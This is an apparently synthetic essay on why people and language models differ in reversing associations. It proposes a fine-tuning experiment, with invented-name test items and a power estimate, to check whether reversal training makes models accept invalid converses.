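The habit of reversing associations is useful for learning words. A child who learns that an animal is called a dog can look for the animal when someone says "dog". But the same habit causes mistakes with rules and probabilities, such as suspecting flu whenever anyone has a fever. Some psychologists have suggested that this single tendency both helps people learn words and leads them to affirm the consequent. It can't be the whole explanation for affirming the consequent, because speakers who say "if" often mean the converse as well.

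Language models have almost the opposite strengths to people. They struggle to recall a new fact in reverse, but the best ones rarely accept an invalid converse in tests of syllogisms. If people make these errors because they have a general habit of reversing statements, training models to have the same habit might lead them to make the same errors. Adding valid reversals one at a time is less risky, and masked training seems to work more like that.

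### Counting converse errors before and after training

Nobody seems to have published counts of a model's converse errors before and after it is trained to reverse facts. Studies of these training methods mostly report recall, sometimes with an average score on standard tests. That average would barely change if a rare error became twice as common.

A suitable experiment would fine-tune several copies of one model on the same invented facts. One copy would train on the facts as written, and each of the others would use a different method, such as reversed text, masked training, identity statements or conclusions written by another model. Two more copies would serve as controls. One would train on deliberately false swaps, to check that the test can detect false inferences. The other would train on the same amount of unrelated text, to measure the effect of extra training alone.

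The questions should cover every kind of relation and use made-up names:

| Training fact | Valid reversal | Swapped statement | Correct verdict on the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zan is heavier than Vok | Vok is lighter than Zan | Vok is heavier than Zan | False |
| Zan is married to Vok | Vok is married to Zan | Vok is married to Zan | True |
| Zan trusts Vok | Vok has the trust of Zan | Vok trusts Zan | Not settled |
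| All blorps are zents | Zents include all blorps | All zents are blorps | Not settled |

Each model would judge statements as true, false or not settled, and would also complete sentences such as "Vok is heavier than ___". For each completion, the researchers should record whether "Zan" comes first and also how likely it is compared with other names, which would reveal a link too weak to change the answer. They should also ask about unrelated false statements. If a model accepts more of those too, it has probably become more willing to agree with any statement.

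The test would need to be fairly large, because good models make few of these errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%, researchers would need about 600 questions of each kind for each model. The test should include some relations that are absent from the reversal training, so that the models can't rely on memorised labels.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the questions with new facts in the prompt. If a model makes false reversals only with facts from its training, it has probably learned incorrect links between particular names. If it also makes them with new facts, it has learned a general habit of reversing statements. That would be more serious because it could affect the model's reasoning about any document it reads.
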